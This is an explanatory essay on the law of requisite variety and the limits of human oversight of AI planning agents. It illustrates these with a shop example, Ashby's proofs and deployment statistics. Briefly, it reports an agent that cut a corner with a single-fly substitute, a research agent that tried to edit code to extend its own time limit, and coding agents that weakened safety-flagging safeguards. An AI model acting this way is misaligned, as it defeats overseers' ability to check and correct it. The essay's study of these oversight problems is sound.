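# Requisite variety and the limits of human oversight of AI agents in organizations

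## The problem of overseeing agents that plan their own work

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal, makes a plan and carries it out with software tools. Suppose the manager of a hardware shop asks one to reduce the stock left over at the end of winter. The agent reads two years of sales records, identifies slow-selling products, marks some down, cancels reorders of others and writes to the suppliers. On Friday it reports that leftover stock should fall by a fifth. The manager has half an hour and must decide what to check. She could test the arithmetic or read the letters. If she reads the list of cancelled reorders instead, she may notice a boiler valve that sells only four times a year, but always to plumbers who buy everything else from her and might go elsewhere if she stopped stocking it.

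Oversight means noticing and correcting an agent's mistakes, and an overseer is the person responsible for doing so. Time and expertise are among the limits on how much one person can oversee, but there is also a theoretical limit. In the 1950s the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby proved the law of requisite variety, which states that a regulator can hold results steady only to the extent that its responses can match the disturbances it faces. Stafford Beer, a British management theorist, built a science of management on this law. Both men wrote long before managers had AI agents to supervise, but their vocabulary fits the problem of overseeing them fairly well.

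### From goal to plan to execution

Agents that plan their own work have two main parts. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, interprets the goal and breaks it into steps. An action layer then carries out the steps through files, databases, browsers and other software the user has connected. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, calls the difference between what a user asks for and what the agent does the goal-plan-execution gap. Errors can arise in planning or in execution. The model may misread the goal, so that even faultless execution delivers the wrong result. The agent may also lose track of a sound plan, mishandle an unusual case or cut a corner to finish.

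In one case, a laboratory testing coding agents on routine research tasks gave an agent tracking data from a video of fruit flies near a small LED. The agent had to compare how fast the flies moved with the light on and off. The laboratory normally computes an average for each fly and then averages across the flies, but the agent used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's mean speed, so the answer fell within the permitted tolerance and would have passed a check of the output alone. The researchers found the substitution only when they reviewed how the agent had worked.

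The case shows that an agent can reach a correct-looking result by a bad procedure. In the shop, the same one-fifth fall in leftover stock could come from sensibly cancelling orders for snow shovels in March or from mistakenly cancelling orders for boiler valves in November. A single laboratory's benchmark is weak evidence of how often this happens, however, and these researchers had the job of examining the agent's procedure, unlike a shop manager on a Friday.

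Older software also has bugs, but users delegate more to agents. Passi and Singh distinguish delegating action, the performance of a task, from delegating discretion, the judgment about what procedure to follow. If the manager had written a rule in her stock system to cancel any line selling fewer than five units a year, she would have delegated only action, and the foolish threshold would have been her own. Instead, the agent chose the criterion, and she can't check it against her instructions because they didn't mention one.

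Some agents propose the work as well as plan it. In 2024 Sakana AI introduced the AI Scientist, which the company said could generate research ideas, run the experiments, analyse the data and write up the results. Passi and Singh recount that its developers had set a time limit on experiments, and that when some ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. The developers saw this in their own testing. The case may be as much a lesson about keeping limits out of an agent's reach as about agents that propose their own work.

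When an agent works on an assigned task, its overseer can judge the work against the goal she set, even if she worded it loosely. She has no such standard when the agent proposes and starts its own projects. Suppose the shop's agent, unprompted, opens talks with a supplier of garden furniture. The manager made no request to compare this with, so she has to work out whether the shop should sell garden furniture at all, what else it could do with the money and floor space, and whether the plan conflicts with another project the agent has started. She also loses control of the pace, because the number of projects she has to judge now depends on how many the agent starts. The fly laboratory gave its agents well-scoped tasks, so applying its lessons to self-started projects is extrapolation, and probably makes overseeing them look easier than it is.

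### Four ways of overseeing

An overseer can approve each action before the agent takes it, watch the agent and interrupt it, set limits in advance, or audit the work afterwards. In practice, most oversight combines these methods.

An approval prompt asks the overseer to allow or refuse one proposed action. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users that the product would ask permission before taking consequential actions and that they would always be in control. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) are warier of putting a "human in the loop". If the person's job is to approve a decision the machine has already computed, and the designers left no room for independent judgment, the approval is a formality.

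When an overseer watches, the agent doesn't wait for her. She follows a live plan or a log of its actions and steps in when something looks wrong, which requires her to know what wrong looks like while the agent is still moving. A researcher in the fly laboratory had a neat check for one analysis. He plotted the positions of the left and right front legs, and since a walking fly's legs alternate, the two lines should rise and fall in opposition. If they didn't, something upstream had already failed. The check is cheap, though only for someone who knows how flies walk, and it has holes. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame and leave the plot looking perfectly plausible. (The laboratory did not in fact watch its agents continuously. It ran them and examined the traces, so the pressure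 of doing this live would come on top.)

Limits set in advance cover which folders and accounts an agent can reach, how much money or computing time it can use, and which actions it can never take without a person. These limits work at any speed. Manheim and Homewood give the example of automatic control of fuel-injector pumps, which act too quickly for human oversight. Engineers can set such limits for the pumps because they can list every situation in which the limits have to apply. Nobody can list every such situation for a goal like "have less stock left over". Adding instructions helps up to a point, but Passi and Singh note that an agent may misinterpret the goal if the guidance is sparse, while a user who gives exhaustive guidance has already done most of the work she wanted to delegate.

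The remaining option is auditing, in which the overseer reconstructs what happened from outputs and records. One problem is the volume of records. Passi and Singh cite a study of a system of five cooperating agents that had to name the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages before answering, and the log ran to 7,230 words. An audit can also come too late, since the plumbers may have found another shop by the time the manager finds the cancelled valves.

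Passi and Singh count only three practices, because they treat approval points as part of real-time monitoring. The two are worth separating because an agent awaiting approval does nothing until the overseer answers, whereas an overseer who is only watching must be fast enough to intervene in time. Manheim and Homewood reserve the word "control" for operational measures before or during a system's use, and "oversight" for later review and governance, so they would class approving, interrupting and limiting as control. Common usage puts all four practices under oversight, which is more convenient for comparing them. Manheim and Homewood's distinction is still useful in practice, because an audit prevents nothing until somebody uses its findings to change a permission or a limit.

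### Counting what a manager can handle

To judge how much oversight is enough, the manager still needs a way to compare what she faces with what she can do about it. This comparison is easiest to understand in the shop before the agent arrived, when customers came to the counter.

Variety is the number of states, actions or outcomes that an observer can tell apart, or the base-2 logarithm of that number, in bits. If a shop manager can tell apart sixteen kinds of customer request, such as a refund, a cut key or a tap washer, the requests have a variety of 16, or 4 bits, since 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. Variety depends on the observer, so the same requests have a variety of only 2, or 1 bit, at a till that records just sales and returns.

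An essential variable is a quantity that must stay within limits for the organization to survive or meet its purpose. For the shop, cash is one, and the number of plumbers who keep coming back is probably another. A disturbance is anything that would push results away from where they should be unless something responds to it, such as a request that will make the shop lose a customer if nobody deals with it. A regulator is whatever responds to disturbances and so keeps results acceptable. It may be a person, a machine or a team of both, and at this counter it is the manager and her staff.

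According to Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), a good regulator "blocks the flow of variety from disturbances to essential variables". Someone in a room with the blinds drawn and a very good air-conditioner can't tell what the weather is like outside, and passengers on a plane with a good automatic pilot can't tell that the air is gusty. By this standard, a well-run shop's cash would look much the same after a week of easy customers as after a week of difficult ones.

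The blocking can be passive or active. Ashby contrasts a tortoise, whose shell makes all kinds of blows and bites nearly harmless, with a fencer who wears no armour and relies on parrying. The fencer needs information about every thrust in time to respond. Limits on an agent work somewhat like the shell. A person who watches an agent and interrupts it is in the fencer's position, and the agent may be much faster than that person.

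Having many responses does not help if they are the wrong ones. Ashby illustrates this with an exercise about a butler who knows that one guest is coming to dinner but not which. Mr. A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs. B only gin or brandy, and Mr. C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry. The butler can serve whichever guest comes, because sherry suits both men and gin suits Mrs. B. The whisky contributes nothing. If Mrs. B drank only brandy, he could not serve her, however many kinds of whisky he added. Requisite variety means having enough different responses, matched to the disturbances, to keep the essential variables within limits.

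A regulator's effective variety consists of the responses it will actually make, given its information, time and authority. The manager may know how to track down that tap washer, but with nine people in the queue, she'll tell the customer that the shop doesn't stock it.

If a shopkeeper gets more kinds of request than she can handle, she can use attenuation or amplification. Attenuation reduces the variety that reaches a regulator, through limits, filters, summaries or sampling. For example, she might print a returns policy, or tell her staff to bring her only the complaints they can't settle. Amplification increases the range of responses a regulator can make, through staff, tools, delegation or standing rules. She might hire a Saturday assistant who understands plumbing and let him refund anything under £30 without asking.

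Attenuation can hide problems instead of reducing them, which matters a good deal when a manager relies on agents. A clear returns policy may reduce the number of hopeless claims. An assistant who stops passing on complaints also leaves the manager with less to handle, but the complaints remain and the plumbers still leave. The variety no longer reaches the regulator but still affects the essential variable. The agent's Friday summary could be doing either of these things, and she can't tell which from reading it. The agent is also the most powerful amplifier she has ever had, since it can work through more pricing and ordering decisions in a day than she could in a month, and each of those decisions might need correcting.

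### Ashby, Beer and management cybernetics

Ashby (1903–1972) was a psychiatrist and pathologist who trained in medicine at Cambridge and in London. From 1947 to 1959 he directed research at Barnwood House, a psychiatric hospital in Gloucester, and in 1948 he built the homeostat, a machine that returned to equilibrium after a disturbance. His field was cybernetics, the study of communication and control in machines and living things, which Norbert Wiener had named after the Greek for steering a ship. In the preface to his 1956 book, Ashby described his purpose as medical throughout. He wanted the principles for restoring normal function to a sick organism as complicated as a human patient. Within two years, though, he was also applying the law to organizations. He reasoned that one person can process only so much, and that a team of *n* people might have a limit perhaps *n* times as high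 if someone had organized it efficiently.

Beer (1926–2002) spent his career working on that proviso. He left a philosophy course for the wartime army and came to operational research, the use of scientific methods on practical decisions, at the War Office. In the 1950s he persuaded the management of United Steel, a British steelmaker, to fund a department of operations research and cybernetics, which he directed and which had its own Ferranti Pegasus computer. Management cybernetics, the application of cybernetics to running organizations, dates from about 1959, when he published *Cybernetics and Management*. Beer co-founded a consultancy in 1961, spent some years at a publishing company and went independent in 1970. During his career he shortened Ashby's law to "variety absorbs variety", treated the manager's job largely as attenuating and amplifying variety, and developed a model of the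 five functions an organization needs to survive. In 1971 an official of Chile's new socialist government asked him to try his ideas on the country's state-run industries.

Ashby's law became harder to apply exactly when it moved from the hospital to the steelworks. Ashby could list the guests and bottles in his butler example, but nobody can list all the states of a steel company. In management, the law is therefore more useful for finding where responses will run short than for calculating an exact answer. An agent that writes its own plans makes the states even harder to list, and one that starts its own projects adds new states while the manager is still reviewing the existing ones. The question is whether people can have enough variety to regulate such agents, and under what arrangement.

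## What the law of requisite variety proves

Ashby derives the law from a game in which two players, D and R, use a table of letters. D picks a row. R sees which row it is and then picks a column. The letter where the row and column meet is the outcome, and R wins if it is an *a* (in bold below).

| D's move | R picks α | R picks β | R picks γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | b | **a** | c |
| Row 2 | **a** | c | b |
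| Row 3 | c | b | **a** |

R can always win on this table by answering row 1 with β, row 2 with α and row 3 with γ. R can also always force a *b* or a *c*, so a third person could name a letter before each round and get it every time, whatever D did. Ashby concludes that control depends on regulation, since anyone who wants to choose a result needs something to cancel the other influences on it. A manager who sets an AI agent a goal is in the same position as the person naming the letters.

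In terms of regulation, D's row is a disturbance, R is the regulator, R's column is a response, and the letters are states of an essential variable. D can be something impersonal, such as a cold draught over a heated water-bath. The table shows what happens when each response meets each disturbance, which R cannot change. Disturbances that occur together count as a single row. If a shop faces eight kinds of trouble with suppliers and eight with customers, and any of the first can coincide with any of the second, its table has 64 rows.

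Other tables are less kind to R. Ashby's next one has five rows and four columns.

| D's move | R picks α | R picks β | R picks γ | R picks δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | b | d | **a** | **a** |
| Row 2 | **a** | d | **a** | d |
| Row 3 | d | **a** | **a** | **a** |
| Row 4 | d | b | **a** | b |
| Row 5 | d | **a** | b | d |

Every row contains an *a*, so R can still force that letter. If R wants a *b*, D can prevent it by picking row 3, and no combination of moves produces a *c*. R has less control here than on the first table, even though it has more responses.

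### Why few responses leave many outcomes

Ashby considers only tables in which no column contains the same outcome twice, because hardly anything is true of all possible tables. On such a table, if R keeps giving the same response, every change in D's move changes the outcome, so R has to vary its response to keep the outcome steady.

Suppose the table has *r* rows and *c* columns, and R has decided how to answer each row. That plan picks out one cell in every row, or *r* cells altogether. Any single outcome appears at most once in each column, so it can fill at most *c* of the chosen cells. If the plan produces *m* different outcomes, they can fill at most *m* × *c* cells between them. They have to fill all *r*, so *m* × *c* must be at least *r*. In other words:

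number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

With 64 disturbances and 4 responses, at least 64 ÷ 4 = 16 different outcomes will occur once every disturbance has occurred. In bits, 6 bits of disturbance minus 2 bits of response leaves at least 4 bits of outcome. Doubling the responses to eight removes one more bit and leaves at least eight outcomes, an example of how, in Ashby's phrase, "variety can destroy variety". The regulator, R, would need at least 64 responses to have any chance of holding the result to one outcome.

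This is a minimum, and R may not be able to reach it. Ashby illustrates the proof with a table of nine rows and three columns, for which the formula gives a minimum of three outcomes. On that table R can't get below five, because five of the rows share no outcomes with one another. The formula assumes that the cells are arranged as conveniently as possible, but they often aren't, as in the example of the butler with a cellar full of whisky.

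The formula also measures how many different outcomes occur, not whether they are good. A shop that loses the same amount of money every month has no variety in its results. Ashby deals with this by defining a set of acceptable outcomes, such as any temperature between 36 and 37 °C for the water-bath. If a shop can accept sixteen different results, four responses might be enough for 64 disturbances, provided they lead to those sixteen. An acceptable result can also involve movement. A driver on a winding road keeps the car at nearly the same distance from the verge by constantly turning the wheel.

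### Responses have to carry information

The counting version treats all disturbances alike and assumes that R sees each of them. A second version drops both assumptions by using entropy, a measure from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. Entropy is the average uncertainty, in bits, about which state something is in. For 64 equally likely disturbances, it is 6 bits. It is lower if some disturbances are more common than others, just as a loaded coin is easier to predict than a fair one.

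H(D) is the entropy of the disturbances, H(R) that of the responses, and H(E) that of the outcomes. H(R|D) is the uncertainty that remains about the response once the disturbance is known. It is zero if a fixed rule determines the response from the disturbance, and it equals H(R) if the response is independent of the disturbance.

The proof needs one condition, which does the work of the ban on repeated outcomes. For a known response, the outcome must be at least as uncertain as the disturbance, so that H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R). Ashby then argues as follows. The total uncertainty about D and R is the same whichever of them one learns first:

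H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R)

By the condition, putting H(E|R) in place of H(D|R) can only make the right-hand side larger or leave it alone:

H(D) + H(R|D) ≤ H(R) + H(E|R)

Knowing the response cannot, on average, make the outcome more uncertain, so H(E|R) is no larger than H(E). Putting H(E) in its place and rearranging gives the law:

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R)

The difference H(R) − H(R|D) is the amount by which knowing the disturbance reduces the uncertainty about the response. This is called mutual information, and it measures how much information the response carries about the disturbance. Under the law, the uncertainty left in the outcome is therefore at least the uncertainty of the disturbance minus this mutual information.

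Suppose a shop receives 64 equally likely kinds of complaint, and the manager has four replies (refund, exchange, repair or refuse). Suppose too that no reply has the same result for two kinds of complaint. Her results then depend on how she chooses among the replies, as follows (figures in bits).

| How the manager replies | Entropy of replies | Entropy once the complaint is known | Information carried | Least entropy of outcomes |
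|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always refunds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Picks one of the four at random | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Hears only "goods" or "service" (equally likely), then picks at random from two replies kept for each | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Hears the whole complaint and follows a rule that uses all four equally | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Random replies are as varied as well-informed ones, yet they regulate no better than giving the same reply every time. (An overseer who approves everything an agent proposes is in the first row.) The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen made this a separate principle in *The Law of Requisite Knowledge*. A system without knowledge, Heylighen argued, has to try actions blindly, and a blind choice is less likely to suit when disturbances are more varied. Having more possible actions also makes the selection harder. Ashby and Roger Conant had taken a similar idea further in 1970,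 with a theorem that every good regulator must be a model of what it regulates.

Rare events barely affect entropy because it is an average, and this weakness matters for oversight. A disaster with a chance of one in a thousand adds about a hundredth of a bit, even if it would close the shop. The counting version gives that disaster a full row, but it does the same for every trivial complaint, so neither version accounts for how serious a mistake is.

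Shannon had already proved something very similar about messages. His tenth theorem shows that when noise corrupts a message, a separate correction channel can remove only as much noise as its capacity to carry information allows. In Ashby's law, disturbance corresponds to the noise, the regulator to the correction channel, and a steady result to a message that never changes. Ashby recalled in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (1958) that he noticed the connection only after finding his own law.

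For people who oversee things, the most useful form of the law is that nobody can regulate more than their capacity to take in and pass on information allows. Ashby applied this to dictators. By the law, Hitler's own power to regulate Germany was only that of one man, although people commonly said his control was total. Other people must have done any further regulation.

### When a regulator need not match its environment

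Many writers state the law more strongly than Ashby proved it. In *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization*, Gershenson (2014) says that a controller must have at least as much variety as whatever it controls. For example, a factory robot that installs four types of screw must be able to handle six situations when two more types are added. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) present a similar rule as a theorem in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, which argues that cybernetics can supply the missing theory of AI agents. In *Core and Periphery as Closed-System Precepts for Engineering General Intelligence*, Cody, Shadab and colleagues (2022) also say that a regulator can fully determine the outcome only if its variety equals or exceeds that of its environment.

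The rule is correct for tables in which no column repeats an outcome, but people tend to leave out that condition when they quote the law. *Requisite Variety and the Difference that Makes a Difference*, which introduces a reprint of Ashby's 1968 essay on the subject, says that many references to the law have little connection with what Ashby wrote, or distort it.

Ashby's five-row table is a counterexample to the stronger rule. Column γ gives an *a* in four of the five rows, so R can respond with γ in those four and β in the fifth. Two responses are therefore enough to keep the outcome at *a* against five disturbances. Similarly, the robot might not need any new drivers if the two new screws happened to fit a driver it already had.

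Ashby extended the proof to cover such cases. If an outcome can appear up to *k* times in a column, it can fill up to *k* × *c* of the chosen cells, and the minimum number of outcomes falls to *r* ÷ (*k* × *c*). With 64 disturbances, four responses and up to four appearances in each column, the minimum drops from sixteen outcomes to four. In bits, the minimum is 6 − 2 − 2 = 2.

Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn, in *The Law of Requisite Variety* (Principia Cybernetica Web, 2001), call the extra term buffering and label it K. They reject the claim that a regulator must always match its environment, because the claim leaves K out. In the shop, a fortnight's spare stock is a buffer. If a delivery is up to fourteen days late, the shelves stay full without anyone doing anything. But buffers cost money, and this one runs out if the delivery is any later.

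Heylighen and Joslyn's other example is a bacterium that looks for food and avoids poison. It has only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement, yet it copes with a complicated environment. This is a weaker counterexample than Ashby's table. Twenty successive choices between two actions make more than a million different sequences, so over a whole journey the bacterium has far more than two responses. Its surroundings also make the task easier, since most random moves out of a poisonous spot lead somewhere better.

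A regulator can also ignore any difference that doesn't affect its essential variables. Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, considers a thermostat with a scale from 0 to 100 °C. The thermostat can only switch the heater on or off, so the only difference that counts is whether the room is above or below the set temperature, however many degrees are marked on the scale. Similarly, two people can face different varieties in the same lake. Someone who looks after its water level needs to know about flows in and out, while someone who looks after its wildlife needs to know about the populations of several species.

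These exceptions explain how regulation is possible. Wang and colleagues write that an agent can complete tasks robustly only if both its possible outputs and its internal states match the variety of its environment. Taken literally, this would rule out nearly all useful work, because an ordinary office computer can be in more states than any agent could distinguish. But most of those states don't affect the task. Wang and colleagues partly concede this when they advise building agents that work within a compressed, task-relevant part of what they could represent and do.

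Writers disagree about how much spare variety a regulator should have. Principia Cybernetica Web recommends maximizing it, because the disturbances a system might meet are unlimited. Berrisford prefers a lean controller that knows as little as it needs to, partly because unused data is often of poor quality. Lean control takes fewer resources, but it works only if someone has correctly identified what matters. For example, a till that records only sales and returns can't help a manager who later needs to know which of her customers are plumbers.

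Berrisford adds that a regulator may share its essential variable with others who are pushing it in a different direction, a limit that no amount of variety removes. The designer of a machine can give one controller exclusive charge of a variable, but a manager trying to keep stock levels down may find that a salesperson and a supplier's discount are both pushing them up. In Ashby's game, these pressures are part of D, the disturbances.

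### Effective variety and time

A regulator's effective variety may fall well short of its intrinsic variety, which is the term Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) use in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* for what it could do in principle. A heating system may be powerful enough for the coldest night of the year, but if someone has set it never to run at full power, the room will still get cold. Schwaninger and Scheef (2016), in *A Test of the Viable System Model*, drew a similar distinction between the states a system can assume and those it does assume.

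Chin and colleagues hold that the law refers to effective variety. Ashby is less definite, since he writes of the moves that R "uses, or has available". But the entropy version supports Chin and colleagues, because H(R) covers only the responses R makes, and the mutual information covers only the part of those responses that depends on the disturbance. A refund policy that nobody is confident enough to apply therefore adds nothing to either quantity.

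Lack of authority limits effective variety, just as lack of knowledge does. The shop's Saturday assistant may see what is wrong with a £45 tap and know that the customer deserves her money back, but he can refund only up to £30 without asking. The manager deliberately accepts this loss of variety. Chin and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a delivery company, which rarely gives its drivers unlimited discretion. Drivers with more discretion could respond to more situations, but they would also have more ways to act against the company's goals. An organization makes the same trade-off when it restricts an AI agent.

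Another of their examples is less convincing as a case of variety. They argue that a heater too weak for a blizzard lacks requisite variety. But such a heater could have a hundred settings and fail on every one. It lacks the single response that a blizzard calls for, and adding more of the responses it already has would not help.

Responses also have to come often enough. Chin and colleagues imagine a thermostat that measures the temperature once a year. The room will not stay comfortable however powerful the heater is, because the system lacks what they call temporal variety. They make the same point about a democracy whose elections are too far apart.

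The entropy version can be used to calculate a rate. Suppose a manager faces ten disturbances an hour, each worth 6 bits and independent of the others, with nothing to buffer them. She has time to deal with every second one, choosing from four responses. The disturbances bring 60 bits an hour and her responses carry at most 10, so at least 50 bits an hour get through to the results. If she had time to deal with all ten, at least 40 bits would still get through. To reduce that further, she would need a wider choice of responses.

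Delay limits oversight in a different way. In Ashby's game, R sees the row and responds before the outcome appears. A manager who learns on Friday what an agent did on Tuesday is too late to prevent Tuesday's mistakes. The information helps her only if she can still undo them or if later mistakes resemble them.

An overseer can therefore have enough authority to act but too little information to use it well. Wang and colleagues conclude that designers should ensure the communication link is adequate before they try to improve the controller's decisions. De Raadt (1992) argued in *Cybernetic Filters and Management Information Systems* that the law also determines how long a company takes to respond to disturbances. He examined filters that would spare managers the usual volume of computer printout and send each disturbance to the level best able to handle it.

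### The charge that the law is a tautology

Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, called the law "a limited tautology". In his view, people who treat it as an empirical truth ignore a wide class of phenomena that contradict it and may miss options when they design controllers. He still thought it offered one useful strategy in certain situations.

Ashby wrote that the law of requisite variety "owes nothing to experiment" and compared it to the fact that four objects can form a square while three cannot. No new circuit or material could overturn the law, because it describes how letters can be arranged in a table.

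The law of requisite variety can be true by mathematics alone and still be worth knowing. Few people would guess, for example, that a manager with four random replies regulates no better than one with a single reply. Control engineers don't dismiss results about linear systems for being theorems, and Casti (1985), in *Canonical Models and the Law of Requisite Variety*, showed that the law is equivalent to a fundamental theorem about those systems. He also related it to reachability (whether inputs can drive a system to a given state) and observability (whether a system's outputs reveal what state it is in).

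The stronger part of Dewhurst's objection concerns how people use the law. When a company appears to regulate more than its variety should allow, a defender can say that something must have buffered the disturbances, or that some of them didn't matter. Either reply may be right, but a defender who makes it only after the event hasn't used the law to predict anything about the company. To get a prediction from the law, someone has to specify beforehand which disturbances, responses and outcomes count. Whether two disturbances lead to different results is then a question about customers and suppliers, and the answer can be wrong.

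His warning about missed options is also fair, at least as a criticism of the popular version of the law. A manager who believes she must match every disturbance will hire more staff, when she might do better to hold more stock, stop selling a troublesome product or accept a wider range of results. The full law allows for these three options through K, the number of disturbances and the set of acceptable outcomes, respectively.

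Studies of real companies test this second kind of claim. In *Requisite Variety and Firm Performance*, Vogus and Sutcliffe object that earlier tests measured variety but not whether it was requisite. A firm's staff might be very diverse in ways that have nothing to do with the problems it faces. They set out to test the effects of requisite variety on how well 174 newly listed software firms noticed risks, innovated and performed. Such data can show whether a way of measuring variety helps to predict success, but they can't confirm or refute the theorem, which rests on mathematical proof.

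### Whether anyone can count variety

A more practical objection is that a system's variety has no single value, because it depends on the observer. In an example from Schwaninger and Ott's *What is variety engineering and why do we need it?* (2023), a light bulb has two states for someone reading a book but at least three for an electrician, because a bulb that is off may be intact or broken.

Their other example shows how quickly the number of possible designs can change. They describe a catering business by five features, such as its products and its distribution channels, with four options for each. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 possible designs, or 10 bits. When they use eleven features instead, the total rises to more than four million, or 22 bits, although neither the business nor its customers have changed. Fixing four of the eleven features would reduce the total to 16,384.

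Berrisford concludes that the variety of a large business is incalculable, since it may track thousands of variables. With just a thousand yes-or-no variables, the number of possible states has more than 300 digits. Lowe and Tinker (1976), however, tried to make the idea measurable. In *The Architecture of Requisite Variety*, they turned a cybernetic model of management into a list of things to observe in an enterprise and proposed instruments for measuring them.

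Part of the answer is that the count depends on the observer's purpose but isn't arbitrary. Once people agree on an essential variable and on which outcomes are acceptable, two disturbances can share a row unless some response works for one and fails for the other. For someone who cared only about food poisoning, most of the caterer's four million designs would reduce to a handful. The useful question is then whether every remaining row has a response that works. The butler could find out that he needed two bottles for three guests without calculating anybody's variety.

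This doesn't protect an observer who puts two disturbances in the same row by mistake. The shop's agent made this mistake with the boiler valve, which looks like any other slow-moving product in the sales record. The valve differed in who bought it, and a more careful count of the same record would not have revealed that.

A partial count of disturbances is often enough, however, because the law can prove only that a regulator will fail. Suppose someone lists 64 disturbances, shows that no response gives the same outcome for any two of them, and finds that the overseer has four responses. At least sixteen outcomes will occur, however many disturbances the list leaves out, because adding disturbances can't remove any outcomes. If the organization can tolerate only ten, the arrangement is inadequate and nobody needs to finish the list. But a partial list can't show that an arrangement is adequate,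 because an overseer who has a good response to every disturbance on it may still meet one that nobody listed.

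## How planning agents add to what must be regulated

Each mistake an AI agent could make adds a row to Ashby's table, and an agent that plans its own work adds more rows than a program with a fixed procedure. It can take more courses of action, does more work per hour than the people around it, and can influence which projects exist.

### Counting the possible plans

Suppose the shop's agent picks one of five treatments for each of twenty slow-selling products. It can leave the product alone, mark it down by a tenth, mark it down by half, cancel the reorder or send the stock back. Two products allow 5 × 5 = 25 plans, three allow 125, and twenty allow 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion. A manager who judged one plan a second would need about three million years to judge them all. Each choice among five options carries about 2.32 bits, so twenty choices carry about 46 bits.

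The agent follows only one plan, and she can read it. The figure also greatly overstates the variety she has to regulate, because most of the plans lead to results that the shop would treat alike. Suppose that for seventeen of the products, cash and customers stay within acceptable limits whatever the agent does. The other three leave 125 combinations, or about 7 bits. If the only harmful treatment for those three is cancelling the reorder, eight combinations remain, or 3 bits.

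Agents don't choose at random either, and the entropy version of the law accounts for this. If the agent independently gives each product the usual treatment nine times in ten, and otherwise picks evenly among the other four treatments, the entropy of its plan is about 13 bits instead of 46. Even so, only about one plan in eight would follow the usual treatment throughout. The average plan would contain two departures, and the manager would have to find them.

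*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, examined nearly a million tool calls (single uses of outside software by an agent). Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. However, Claude classified each call in isolation, so this figure would not include a run of steps that a user could reverse one by one but not together.

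Steps that are harmless individually can also cause harm together. Marking down one product by half does the shop no harm, but marking down fifteen might leave it unable to pay wages in February. With twenty products and five treatments, the manager could form an opinion on each of the 100 individual decisions. But there are 190 pairs of products and 25 ways to treat each pair, which makes 4,750 combinations before she considers any group of three. Most pairs are unrelated, but she still has to know which ones matter, just as she has to know which three products matter. The boiler valve example shows how easily an agent working from sales records can get this wrong.

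The count of 95 trillion plans also assumes that the agent has only five treatments, so it is too low in this respect, though too high in another. An agent with access to files and software may find an action that nobody listed, as did the system that tried to extend its own time limit. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

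### Longer runs and more finished tasks

Each extra step multiplies the number of possible plans, so going from 20 steps to 40 doubles the variety from 46 bits to 93. How much an agent does between human contacts matters more to an overseer.

Anthropic timed how long Claude Code, its coding agent, worked before it finished, asked a question or the user interrupted. The median stretch of work lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one stretch in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

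A better model may shorten these times by finishing the same job sooner, while a user who trusts the agent may lengthen them by giving it a bigger job. The times rose smoothly, without jumping when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks capability was only part of the cause. The longest times also fell somewhat after mid-January, as the number of users doubled. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. People stepped in less and got better results, at least in software, where they can often run the code to see whether it works.

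Many overseers now have several agents running at once, which the length of one agent's run doesn't capture. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report subtitled *The jagged frontier* and published in November, describes how the company's researchers use coding agents. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), and more than two thirds of the researchers had average daily peaks of at least four agents at a time. No researcher could watch about 46 hours of agent work in a day.

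Oversight might still get easier if agents needed less help. EconoTimes reports OpenAI's estimates of how often agents completed delegated research tasks without human intervention, grouped by how long each task would take a person.

| Time a person would need | Completed unaided, March 2026 | Completed unaided, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

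The rates depended heavily on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so some of the improvement may come from people learning what to delegate.

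The success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October, but the work of oversight fell by less than half, because 54 of every 100 tasks still failed or needed help, down from 77. If researchers delegated 43% more of these tasks, the number needing attention would return to its March level. No one knows beforehand which tasks will need attention, either.

Even a successful task may have taken up a person's time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report with the same main title, found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged success, and it may well have counted an agent that got the right answer from a single fruit fly as successful. The published rates exclude tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

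### More proposals than anyone can review

Suppose an organization has ten agents and each makes six proposals a day. A reviewer who works eight hours a day and has no other duties can spend 8 minutes on each of the 60 proposals. If a proper review takes 40 minutes, she can do 12 a day, and the other 48 go unreviewed. If the agents have to wait for her answer, the queue will hold 240 proposals after a five-day week, and she would need another 20 working days to clear it. The organization would need five full-time reviewers to keep up.

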